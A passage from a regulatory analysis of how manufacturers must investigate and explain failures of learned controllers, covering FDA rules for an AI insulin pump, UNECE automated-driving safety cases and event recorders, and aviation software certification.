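- its own malfunctions and those that connected devices report
- alarms, alerts and acknowledgements
- gains and losses of connection

This list omits glucose readings, the network's other inputs, and the network's weights. The record's stated purpose is to let people audit communications between devices and share information with the companies responsible for those devices. The record would show that the controller ordered a large dose and that the pump delivered it, but an investigator could not replay the decision from that alone.

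The closed-loop guidance goes further and recommends logging system variables and parameters, mode changes, user inputs and anything else "essential to conduct a root cause analysis". For a learned controller, that should include everything needed for a replay. A manufacturer could log less and still meet the listed minimum, but a reviewer could ask how it would then investigate an overdose.

### Why the decision-support exemption does not help

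One part of US device law does make a product's legal status depend on whether someone can check its reasoning. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
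2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that this was one of two unannounced changes that freed some wellness features and decision-support tools from device regulation. The agency now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. To satisfy the fourth condition, the software or its labelling should tell the clinician which inputs it used, explain in plain language how the algorithm works, and describe the data and validation behind it.

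The pump's controller fails almost every condition. It processes a continuous signal from a glucose sensor and sends commands to the pump instead of recommendations to a professional. Nobody has time to review the basis for a dose before the next one, five minutes later. Better explanations would not change this, because a controller that acts by itself is a device even if it is perfectly readable.

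The exemption also requires less than a faithful explanation. A doctor who can see the patient's weight, recent readings and the relevant treatment guideline can judge whether a suggested dose is sensible, even if the software reached it in some other way. In ISO/IEC terms, a good justification may be enough. That is reasonable when the doctor makes the decision, because the doctor can still catch a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient.

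### Where the duty to find causes lies

Since 2 February 2026, FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard on quality management for medical devices. Its clause on corrective action requires manufacturers to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) so that it does not recur. They must document a procedure for "determining the causes of nonconformities", check that the remedy does not make the device less safe, and review whether the remedy worked. The older US rules, which the draft AI guidance still quotes, required manufacturers to identify "existing and potential causes of nonconforming product". FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar as a whole.

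Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. If the report is incomplete, the manufacturer must explain why and send any further information it later obtains.

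| Text | Binding? | What it contains on causes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI guidance | No | Monitor "potential causes of undesirable changes in performance" |
| Closed-loop guidance | No | Design and log so that root cause analysis is possible |
| Special controls, 862.1356 | Yes | Store critical events; plan who investigates among the connected manufacturers |
| ISO 13485 | Yes | Determine the causes of nonconformities and eliminate them |
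| Reporting rules, Part 803 | Yes | Investigate each event and evaluate its cause |

The causes listed in the AI guidance are mostly changes around the model, such as a new mix of patients, a shift in the input data or corrupted records. The dinner-time rule is none of these, because it was there on the first day and performance never drifted. FDA also states in a footnote that the draft is not meant to advise on reporting deaths and serious injuries. So a compliance team that works only from the AI guidance will find little on what to do after an overdose.

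The binding duties are stronger, but they do not specify how far an investigation must go. The pump's manufacturer could report that a faulty sensor caused the overdose. This is true and passes the but-for test, since the pump would not have given the large dose without the false rise in the sensor's reading. It is also convenient for the manufacturer if another company made the sensor. The manufacturer could then replace the sensor and close the file without changing the network, which would respond the same way to the next false rise at dinner.

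Two of the rules give a manufacturer reason to look beyond the sensor fault. The special controls require a plan for dividing investigations with the makers of connected devices, so the sensor company may ask why the same fault did no harm in the morning. The review of whether the remedy worked could also reopen the case if overdoses continue. A manufacturer should check early whether the same sensor fault led to the same dose at other times, in other wearers and in earlier software versions, because if it did not, the sensor is only part of the cause.

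People could also disagree about what counts as a nonconformity. If the specification requires only that wearers spend a certain share of the day with their glucose in range, a single insulin overdose may not breach it. A specification that limits insulin after an implausible rise in the glucose reading would remove the doubt and give engineers a definite limit to test.

### Retraining under a change control plan

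A significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new submission. In 2022 Congress created an exception, the predetermined change control plan, which lets FDA authorise specified future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for AI. Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended modifications, give the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact.

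For the pump, the plan might allow retraining on new data from the same type of sensor, with the same inputs and architecture. The protocol would specify the test data and passing criteria, such as no decrease in time in range and no increase in severe lows. If a retrained network passes, the manufacturer can release it without going back to FDA, but this permission covers only changes within the plan.

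This structure doesn't require the manufacturer to show why an update fixed a fault. Suppose the manufacturer adds examples of sensor faults to the training data, and overdoses fall. An engineer then feeds the old and new networks the same recorded false rise twice, with the clock set to a different hour each time. The table shows two ways the update might have worked.

| Network | Insulin ordered over an hour, clock set to 7 p.m. | Insulin ordered over an hour, clock set to 10 a.m. |
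|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 units | 1.0 unit |
| Retrained, outcome A | 1.0 unit | 1.0 unit |
| Retrained, outcome B | 2.5 units | 0.5 units |

In outcome A, the network no longer responds to this rise differently at dinner time. In outcome B, it doses more cautiously but still gives five times as much insulin in the evening. Both might pass the protocol because both reduce severe lows. But the network in outcome B may also give too little insulin after real meals, and a larger sensor error could cause the old overdose again. The comparison takes a few minutes, and a manufacturer can make it a pass criterion in the protocol for any update that responds to a known fault.

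The corrective action rules still apply to an update made under a plan. If the manufacturer retrains the network because of an overdose, ISO 13485 requires it to determine a cause and review whether the update was effective. The update would probably count as effective if overdoses fell, so the manufacturer need not prove that it worked by removing the cause it identified.

A plan may also lead a manufacturer to choose the wrong repair. The most direct fix for the dinner-time rule might be to remove the clock from the network's inputs, or to cap the dose after a sudden rise. If the plan covers only retraining, either fix could require a new submission, while retraining would not. A manufacturer can avoid this by including a few targeted repairs in its original plan.

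### Validation instead of explanation?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that clinicians should not rely on explanations of individual outputs. A heatmap on a chest X-ray may show where a model found pneumonia, but not which features of that area led to the finding. Clinicians tend to assume that the model used the features they would have used. Explanations can also be wrong, and usually nobody has measured how often. The paper instead recommends thorough validation on new patients and in new places. It compares this with the way doctors trust drugs such as paracetamol because of evidence from trials, even though nobody fully understands how paracetamol works.

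A later experiment supports their worry. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the predictions came with heatmaps that could have revealed the model's reliance on irrelevant features. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

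Others see more value in explanations. Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine, including patients' ability to make informed choices. In 2022, Sandeep Reddy replied to Ghassemi and colleagues in the same journal, arguing that explainability still has a role in medical AI. These arguments are strongest when a patient and doctor have a choice to discuss, which they rarely do when a pump delivers a dose automatically.

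A more serious problem for controllers is that validation can miss the same cases the model does. FDA's warning about confounders applies here, because a controller that uses the dinner-time rule will do well in a trial where nearly every fast evening rise really is a meal. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, while a retrained network is a new one that needs new evidence.

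Ghassemi and colleagues still see a use for explanation methods in developing, troubleshooting and auditing models, which is where the pump's manufacturer needs them. Their argument is a good reason to leave an explanation of each dose off the wearer's screen and spend the money on better trials. But the manufacturer must still find out why an overdose happened, because validation estimates how often a controller fails and cannot by itself identify what to repair.

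### The four questions

The manufacturer does not have to name the cause of any behaviour in its submission, but ISO 13485 and Part 803 both require it to name the cause after a failure. Their wording is more direct than Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires "necessary investigations". Part 803 also applies to certain malfunctions even if nobody was hurt.

No rule expressly requires anyone to check the explanation against the controller. The required review of a remedy checks the explanation indirectly, because a remedy aimed at the wrong cause may fail, but such a remedy can also succeed by luck, as in outcome B. FDA can question an investigation during an inspection, and weak corrective action has long been one of its most common findings at device companies.

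FDA rules only partly protect the data needed for a check. The special controls require the controller to keep its list of critical events for an "adequate period", but don't specify how long that is. Manufacturers must keep quality records for the device's lifetime, and for at least two years from its release. They must keep files on reportable events for two years from the event or for the device's expected life, whichever is longer. Both of these periods are much longer than the AI Act's six months for logs, but they protect an investigation's paperwork better than the raw readings.

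A wrong explanation can have legal consequences. A device with false or misleading labelling is "misbranded", one made in breach of the quality rules is "adulterated", and selling either is illegal. Submitting a materially false report is a separate offence. FDA can seek recalls, injunctions and civil penalties. The statute caps civil penalties at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustment for inflation. An honest mistake about the cause is harder to penalise. If the manufacturer followed its procedure and blamed the sensor in good faith, the most likely consequence is having to investigate again if there is another overdose.

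## Building the safety case and event record for an automated driving system

Under the new UNECE rules, an authority that approves an automated car mainly reviews the manufacturer's written argument that the car is safe. The rules also require the car to store data from the seconds around a crash, almost certainly including camera images. That is more than US law requires an insulin pump to store about an overdose, but may still be too little to find out why a learned driving model failed.

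UN Regulation No. 185, which remains a draft in treaty law until its objection period ends, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 share core technical requirements. Both cover systems that perform the entire driving task within an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed them for. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that these include systems that can ask a driver to take over. Driver assistance falls under UN Regulation No. 171, whose text on EUR-Lex leaves responsibility with the driver. The same network could therefore need approval under No. 185 or No. 171, depending on whether a person has to watch the road.

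### What the manufacturer has to produce

Japan's representative told the UNECE forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer has to produce five things, and an investigator could learn something different from each.

| Product | What it covers | What it could show after a crash |
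|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | How the company handles risks, suppliers and changes throughout the system's life | Whether someone skipped a step, such as testing an update |
| Safety case | The argument that the car is safe enough, with its evidence | What the engineers believed about the controller |
| Test evidence | Results from simulation, test tracks and public roads | How the controller handled similar situations before |
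| Data storage system | Events, plus detailed data around a trigger such as a collision | What the car sensed and did |
| In-service reports | Serious events and yearly safety data from cars in use | Whether the same failure has happened elsewhere |

Someone outside the team that runs the safety management system has to audit it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, complained that the January 2026 draft of the GTR did not specify how often audits take place or what qualifications auditors need.

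The part of the system that deals with suppliers matters most for explaining a failure, because the company that trained the driving model may not be the one that builds the car. In October 2026 the UK and its approval authority discussed approving a driving system as a separate unit, which a carmaker could install in several car models. The summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UNECE documents, lists possible withholding of information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. Before signing the contract, a carmaker that buys a driving model should secure access to the archived weights, the training records and a way to rerun the model, since it will have much less leverage after a crash.

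### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes a safety case as claims about the system, evidence, and a rationale that links the two. The writer divides each claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each of them. The draft GTR prescribes this structure, with the overall claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver".

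Suppose a learned model drives a car on city streets at up to 50 km/h. One branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On these streets, the car avoids pedestrians at least as reliably as a competent and careful human driver |
| Smaller claim | The car stops for a pedestrian standing in its path |
| Argument | The model recognises pedestrians and brakes for them, and the tests cover the light, weather and speeds it will meet |
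| Evidence | 3,000 simulated approaches and 60 runs on a test track, all without a collision |

The evidence looks strong. If the simulated approaches are independent and representative, 3,000 without a collision put the collision rate below about 0.1% per approach, with 95% confidence. But the argument also contains an explanation, that the model brakes *because* it recognises pedestrians, and these tests may not check it. If the simulator and the track team placed every pedestrian on a marked crossing, a model that had learned to brake for white stripes would have passed as well. Two further tests would separate the explanations:

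| Simulated test | Approaches | Times the car stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Pedestrian on an unmarked stretch of road | 200 | 120 |
| Marked crossing with nobody near it | 200 | 170 |

With these results, the car stops at 85% of empty crossings and fails to stop for 40% of pedestrians elsewhere, so both the explanation and the smaller claim are false. For each explanation in a safety case, an assessor can ask which evidence would have been different if the explanation were false. If none would, the explanation is only plausible. The structure of a safety case makes this question easy to ask because the reasoning is written down, but it does not require anyone to ask it.

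### Who checks the argument

Under Regulation No. 185, a type approval authority reviews the safety case before the car goes on sale. Under the GTR, each country chooses its own assessor, and the United States has no approval step, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for comments on the draft GTR in its January 2026 *Notice and Request for Comment*, and much of the argument was about this difference.

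Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, supported requiring a safety case but wanted it assessed independently, and suggested either evaluation directed by the agency or verification by independent experts. It warned that a safety case could otherwise become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also supported safety cases in principle. It objected to review before sale, saying NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the infrastructure for it, and preferred audits of the documents. The draft separately required an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wanted to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation. It also argued that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases as deeply as the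 GTR envisages.

That last argument supports Consumer Reports' position more than the carmakers'. If the Alliance is right about capacity, an authority in Europe or Japan will also struggle to test the reasoning, and may end up checking whether the file is complete instead. A manufacturer with an honest argument can make the assessor's job easier by listing the explanations it considered and rejected, with the test that ruled out each one.

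The two organisations agree that the human benchmark is vague. Consumer Reports asked how NHTSA would measure equivalence to a careful driver, and the Alliance wanted to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers can quantify the comparison. The Alliance also objected that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without guidance on how many are enough. This is difficult for a learned model because the situations that matter depend on what it has learned. For example, few engineers would think to test an empty crossing unless they suspected that the model was responding to the stripes.

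In September 2026 the UK submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the list includes requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The UK asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it.

### Making simulated tests credible

Nobody can test a car on the road in every situation it may meet, so much of the evidence will come from simulation. The rules require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible (UN News, 2026). The draft GTR even included a request for the qualifications of individual people who work on these tools, which the Alliance called excessive.

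When a model drives from camera images, the simulator's images need to be as credible as its physics. A simulator can reproduce braking distances almost perfectly and still draw a low sun badly, and the model will respond to the flawed image. A direct check is to film real approaches on a track, rebuild each one in the simulator and compare when the model starts to brake. Suppose the average difference is 0.1 seconds at noon and 0.8 seconds at dusk. At 50 km/h the car travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, so the simulator's results at dusk are poor evidence about real streets.

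The same check is also useful after a crash, when investigators will need the simulator for a counterfactual replay. Carmakers that validate only the vehicle dynamics will have to do this work later, under scrutiny from an injured person's lawyer.

Authorities can also run their own tests. The draft GTR lets each country decide whether to do this confirmatory testing, and the Alliance complained that the text did not precisely define the scenarios. That imprecision helps authorities catch false explanations, because a manufacturer that knows the scenarios in advance can train its model to pass them.

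### What the car records

The rules call the recorder a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The expert recommendations for the DSSAD, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describe two kinds of data. The first is a list of time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the operational design domain, or falling back to a safer state. The second is a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

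Visual images became a mandatory data element late in the drafting. In April 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Correction to the DSSAD annex in the draft UNR submission* (2026) proposed requiring them in the UN Regulation, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. A second proposal in May made the same change to the GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026). The UNECE working party on automated vehicles then adopted revised amendments to both texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) confirms that the final June version of the Regulation changed the data recording specifications, although its summary does not mention images. A manufacturer should plan for 14 seconds of images and confirm the details in the data annex of the final text.

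Older rules require less. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives and a person only has to be ready to take over. Inside Global Tech misleadingly groups it with driver assistance. The regulation's recorder logs events such as activation, emergency manoeuvres and requests for the driver to take over, with a time stamp and sometimes a reason code. A code can show that the driver overrode the system by turning the wheel, but not why the system was steering towards a barrier. The list of events does not include camera images.

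The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, resembles the new UN rules in overall design. Both require an audited safety management system, an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and reporting from cars in use. The current consolidated version of the EU regulation dates from 24 March 2026, before the June vote on the UN texts. A manufacturer seeking EU approval now should take its list of data elements from that version and not assume that the UN rule on images applies.

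The recorder's contents are still under discussion. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed changes on "detected objects" and on the precision of the data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* also lists a proposal from Japan that winter for further data elements in the second phase of the rules.

### Whether an investigator could replay the decision

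A seven-second window is long enough to cover most braking decisions. A car at 50 km/h travels 97 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop once it is braking firmly. At 130 km/h the figures are about 253 and 82 metres. The window is less useful for mistakes that develop slowly, such as choosing the wrong lane 15 seconds before a junction.

It also depends on how much past input the model uses. The simulated driver, which makes 20 decisions a second and uses only the last five frames, needs a quarter of a second of history. Another model might hold a memory of a cyclist who disappeared behind a lorry 10 seconds earlier. A replay from the recorded images would start without that memory and could produce a different action, so the manufacturer should also store the model's internal state at the start of the window.

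Image quality is the next problem. A network receives frames at a particular resolution and rate, often from several cameras. Compressed video from one camera may be good enough for a person to see what happened but not for the network to repeat its decision. Limited storage is a weak reason to keep only compressed video. Eight cameras that each produce 20 two-megapixel frames a second would generate 2,240 frames in 14 seconds, or about 4.5 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. Video compressed to 10 megabits a second per camera would take up 140 megabytes. The raw frames would take up about 30 times as much space but still fit easily on a cheap memory card.

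Finally, the investigator needs the network itself. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the rules rest on the assumption that the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving, though they call this a prohibition in their heading. If the assumption holds, every car with a given software version has the same weights, so the version number is enough to identify the model, provided the manufacturer has archived it. If the model's outputs are partly random, the record must also include the random seed.

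With these materials, an investigator could feed the recorded frames to the archived network and confirm that it outputs commands for the same steering and braking. That would rule out some explanations, such as a brake that failed to respond to a correct command. A counterfactual replay would also need the manufacturer's simulator, because the recorder supplies only the starting point.

Getting access to the data may prove harder than storing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, data must be readily available whether the manufacturer keeps them on or off the vehicle. But the Alliance pointed out that the draft GTR gave access to "authorized entities" without defining the term or the legal process for obtaining access. It also objected to showing some of the data, including location, on the car's infotainment screen. National law will have to settle whether an injured pedestrian's expert counts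 as authorised. An expert who receives the recording but not the network can't test the manufacturer's account of the recording.

### Collisions during testing

Under the draft GTR, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". To apply that rule to a collision in testing, someone has to decide what caused it, so causation becomes an issue during approval, before the first car is sold. The Alliance called the requirement unachievable because sensors can become obscured and other road users behave unpredictably. It noted that the rule is absolute, even though a footnote in the draft acknowledges that causation is complicated.

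SAE International tried to clarify the duty. Its proposal, revised on 5 May 2026, set out what a manufacturer would have to do. As GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Clarification on crash causation* (2026) summarises it:

- If the system is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or an authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause and provide an explanation.
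- If the system played a role in causing the collision, the manufacturer must show, before approval, how it has dealt with the causal factors in the final version.
- Collisions after the car goes on sale belong to in-service reporting.

This is SAE's proposal, and manufacturers should not quote it as the rule. The drafting group's status report on GlobalAutoRegs names three proposals the group had accepted since January, and SAE's is not one of them.

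The procedure is still sensible because it connects the explanation to a repair. Suppose a test car brakes hard for a plastic bag and a van hits the car from behind. A traffic court might well blame the van's driver, but the system played a role because the collision would not have happened without the braking. If the manufacturer says that the model mistook the bag for a child, it could replay the approach with the original and repaired networks, once with the bag and once without. The original network should brake only when the bag is there, and the repaired one should not brake in either case. That result would show that the bag triggered the braking and that the repair worked. To test whether the model mistook the bag for a child, the manufacturer would have to vary the bag's size, height and movement and see which of them affect the braking.

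The proposal has two weaknesses. It leaves out simulated collisions, which are the most numerous and the easiest to replay. Its summary also doesn't specify who decides whether the system played a role. If the manufacturer decides, it can skip the second step by finding that the other driver was at fault.

### Reports after the car is on the road

According to Sandhu and colleagues, a manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. The Alliance says reporting under the draft GTR requires "root cause determinations", among other things, and worries that these would reveal trade secrets.

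Carmakers and consumer advocates want to change the reports in opposite directions. The Alliance considers the thresholds too low because buying a bandage at a pharmacy could count as "medical attention" for an injury, and a modern car may need towing after a slight knock damages a sensor. It prefers the thresholds in NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order, to avoid reporting the same event twice.

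Consumer Reports wants each report to include whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant system failed, whether the car asked a person to take over or moved to a safe stop, and whether anyone was assisting remotely. It also asks for the distance driven, because a crash count means little without it. These additions would make the statistics far more useful, but they would not necessarily explain a learned model's mistake. A car can hit a pedestrian because of something its network learned, even on a road it was designed for, with every component working, no request for help and nobody assisting.

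Investigators can at least use reports collected over time to test an explanation. If a manufacturer blames low sun for a series of near misses and fits a hood over the lens, near misses at dusk should become rarer while those at noon stay about the same. The European Commission has been studying measurable warning signs for such monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission tested several on a data set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures can show that a car is driving dangerously more often, but an investigator then has to find out why.

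It is not yet known how well this will work. In April 2026, *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) described safety assessment of cars in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". Guidance on the new rules may help once the UNECE forum adopts it, which could happen in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). It is meant to explain the requirements "without introducing new obligations" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS: Draft guidance and interpretation document*, 2026), so it cannot add a duty to find causes.

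### One network from camera to steering

In a conventional automated car, one program detects objects, another predicts their movement and a third plans the path. If the car hits a pedestrian, an investigator can examine the data these programs passed to each other. If the pedestrian is missing from the list of detected objects, that points to a fault in the first program. If the pedestrian is on the list but the predicted path is wrong, that points to the second. An end-to-end model does the whole job in a single network and does not have to produce such a list.

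Japan raised this at the UNECE drafting group's meeting in October 2026. In a paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, it said that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. It also listed concerns about limited insight into their decisions, reproducibility, and root cause analysis in accident investigations. Japan proposed identifying the main issues first, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then considering amendments.

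Reproducing a system's behavior is easier than finding its root cause if the manufacturer has kept everything a replay needs, although some hardware produces tiny numerical differences between runs. Requiring end-to-end models to output a list of detected objects would not solve the root cause problem, because the network could produce an accurate list and steer by something else. Manalu and colleagues found a similar gap in some of the driving models they tested, which wrote reasons that had little effect on their paths. Requiring manufacturers to preserve the raw inputs and the archived network would be more useful, because it would make counterfactual replay possible.

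In the separate UNECE group on AI, the Netherlands proposed a different approach, in which manufacturers would run an "AI management system" alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and would avoid both special tests for AI products and re-approval of model updates. This would regulate a company's processes rather than the model's individual decisions. It could help investigators greatly if it required companies to archive every released model with its training data. But a company could pass an audit of its processes even if its model brakes for white stripes, and without re-approval, an updated model might reach customers before anyone outside the company has examined it.

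Carmakers want the rules to stay neutral about technology. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued against detailed requirements for simulation staff by quoting the GTR's statement that its drafters had aimed for rules that were "performance based and technology neutral". Neutrality is also practical for learned controllers, because many designs fall between a chain of separate programs and a single network, and a special rule for one type would lead to arguments about which cars it covers.

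A rule with neutral wording can still fit one design better than another. If a recorder has to store detected objects, a conventional car can save the list it used for driving. The maker of an end-to-end model might have to add a separate detector just to fill in that field. An investigator could then easily assume that the driving model had detected a pedestrian when only the added detector had. Manufacturers that do this should clearly label the data as coming from software that played no part in the driving.

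The AI group's reference document, which might have settled some of this, is late. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) shows that the group has a working draft, a set of definitions and a list of uses, but has asked for an extension to June 2027. An agenda for one of its drafting meetings, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, lists planned text on traceability, documentation, data, monitoring and assurance arguments. These topics would help someone judge how a manufacturer built its model, but they do not include explaining a particular action.

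### The four questions

If the Alliance reads the reporting duty correctly, manufacturers probably have to name a cause, at least after a serious event in service. Before approval, the ban on causing collisions makes it hard to avoid the question of cause after a crash in testing. It is unclear how detailed the answer must be, and the drafting group did not report accepting SAE's proposal to specify this. A safety case will also contain explanations of why the controller behaves safely, even if they aren't labelled as explanations.

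An authority can check those explanations during its review and order confirmatory tests, including the test with the empty crossing. But its staff may lack the time or skill to notice that the test is missing. In a country that lets manufacturers certify themselves, there may be no such review.

These rules go further on data than the medical device rules or the AI Act because they specify images and a time window. The manufacturer still has to make sure that the images match what the network received, and that the network's weights, internal memory and seed are saved with them.

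A wrong explanation can have legal consequences if it leads to a car that does not conform to its approval. Under the 1958 agreement, the authority that granted the approval must then ensure that the manufacturer fixes the fault, and other countries can stop sales in the meantime. EU vehicle law also requires member states to penalise false declarations made during approval, and lets the Commission fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. An honest mistake about the root cause would seldom count as a false declaration or make a vehicle non-compliant. In the United States, the Alliance fears that courts will treat manufacturers' internal safety analyses as admissions, and wants legal protection against this. Companies have a reason to keep their analyses vague if they have no protection, but too much protection may mean that an injured person never learns what the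 company found.

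## Certifying a learned function for use in aviation

Aviation authorities approve software largely by checking how engineers developed it, and the draft rules on machine learning extend this approach to data and training. Of the four bodies of rules, these drafts come closest to requiring that an explanation be true, but they leave out many of the controllers whose failures would be hardest to explain.

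Suppose a network steers an airliner along taxiways, using camera images to keep the aircraft on the painted centreline. In nearly all its training images, a joint between two concrete slabs runs directly under the line, and the network has learned to follow mainly the joint. At an older airport, the joint runs four metres to the right of the line, and the aircraft drifts towards it until a wheel leaves the pavement. The manufacturer wrongly attributes the error to glare from the paint, which is a plausible explanation because the taxiway was wet that morning.

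### What certification requires of ordinary software

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the industry standards that the European certification specifications for large aeroplanes refer to: ARP4754A for system development, ARP4761 for safety assessment and DO-178C for software. Engineers first assess how severe a failure could be. That severity determines both the acceptable probability of the failure and the level of rigour required for the software.

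| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion (about 340,000 years) |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million (about 3,400 years) |
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 (about 34 years) |
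| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 (about four months) |

The last column relies on a rule of thumb that $n$ hours without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about $3/n$. Nobody can test for 340,000 years, so engineers develop software with a rigour that matches its level instead of assigning it a probability of failure.

At levels A to C, DO-178C requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For example, if a requirement limits the nosewheel to 10 degrees at speeds above 30 knots, a reviewer can find the line that compares the speed with 30. Engineers have to justify or remove any code that doesn't trace to a requirement.

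The tests must also exercise the code, because code they never reach may do something that nobody specified. At level C, they must run every statement. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Traceability also helps investigators find faults. If hand-written software turns the nosewheel too far, they can follow the command back to a line of code and then to a requirement, and see which was wrong.

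### Where the method breaks

The steering network can have ordinary requirements, such as staying within half a metre of the centreline. But no one writes the next step, the detailed design that would connect this requirement to the network's weights. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation report, CoDANN II, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

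A neural network with fixed weights can give the same output for the same input every time. The paper argues that neural networks fail this assumption, but it is wrong to locate the problem there. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that such a network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The problem is that an engineer could reproduce the drift towards the joint every time and still be unable to trace it to a requirement.

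Coverage testing also fails. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. For the steering network, one image of a dry taxiway would be enough. In hand-written software, an instruction to follow slab joints would be a few lines that no requirement calls for, and a reviewer would question them. In the network, the same rule is spread over thousands of weights that all appear to be in use.

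Much of this does not apply to Level D software, because DO-178C does not require traceability down to the code or structural coverage at that level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) therefore proposes certifying low-criticality learned components under the existing rules. For more critical components, authorities need a substitute for traceability.

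### Levels of authority

EASA published Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper in March 2024. It contains objectives for applicants but is not "definitive or detailed guidance". EASA can still apply the objectives to a particular aircraft project through a Certification Review Item, which settles how the applicant will show compliance on a specific point. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking, makes Issue 2 the basis for the new rules. NPA 2025-07 is the first draft of those rules.

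Both texts classify an AI system by how much authority it has. The table applies the levels to taxiing.

| Level | Who decides | Example | In NPA 2025-07? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The pilot, with better information | Highlights the centreline on a display | Yes |
| 1B | The pilot, with advice | Suggests a steering correction | Yes |
| 2A | The system, directed by a pilot who can override it | Steers along a route the pilot has chosen | Yes |
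| 2B | The system and the pilot, working towards a shared goal | Steers, and agrees changes of route with the pilot | Yes |
| 3A | The system, with a person who steps in when alerted | Taxis with a remote supervisor | No |
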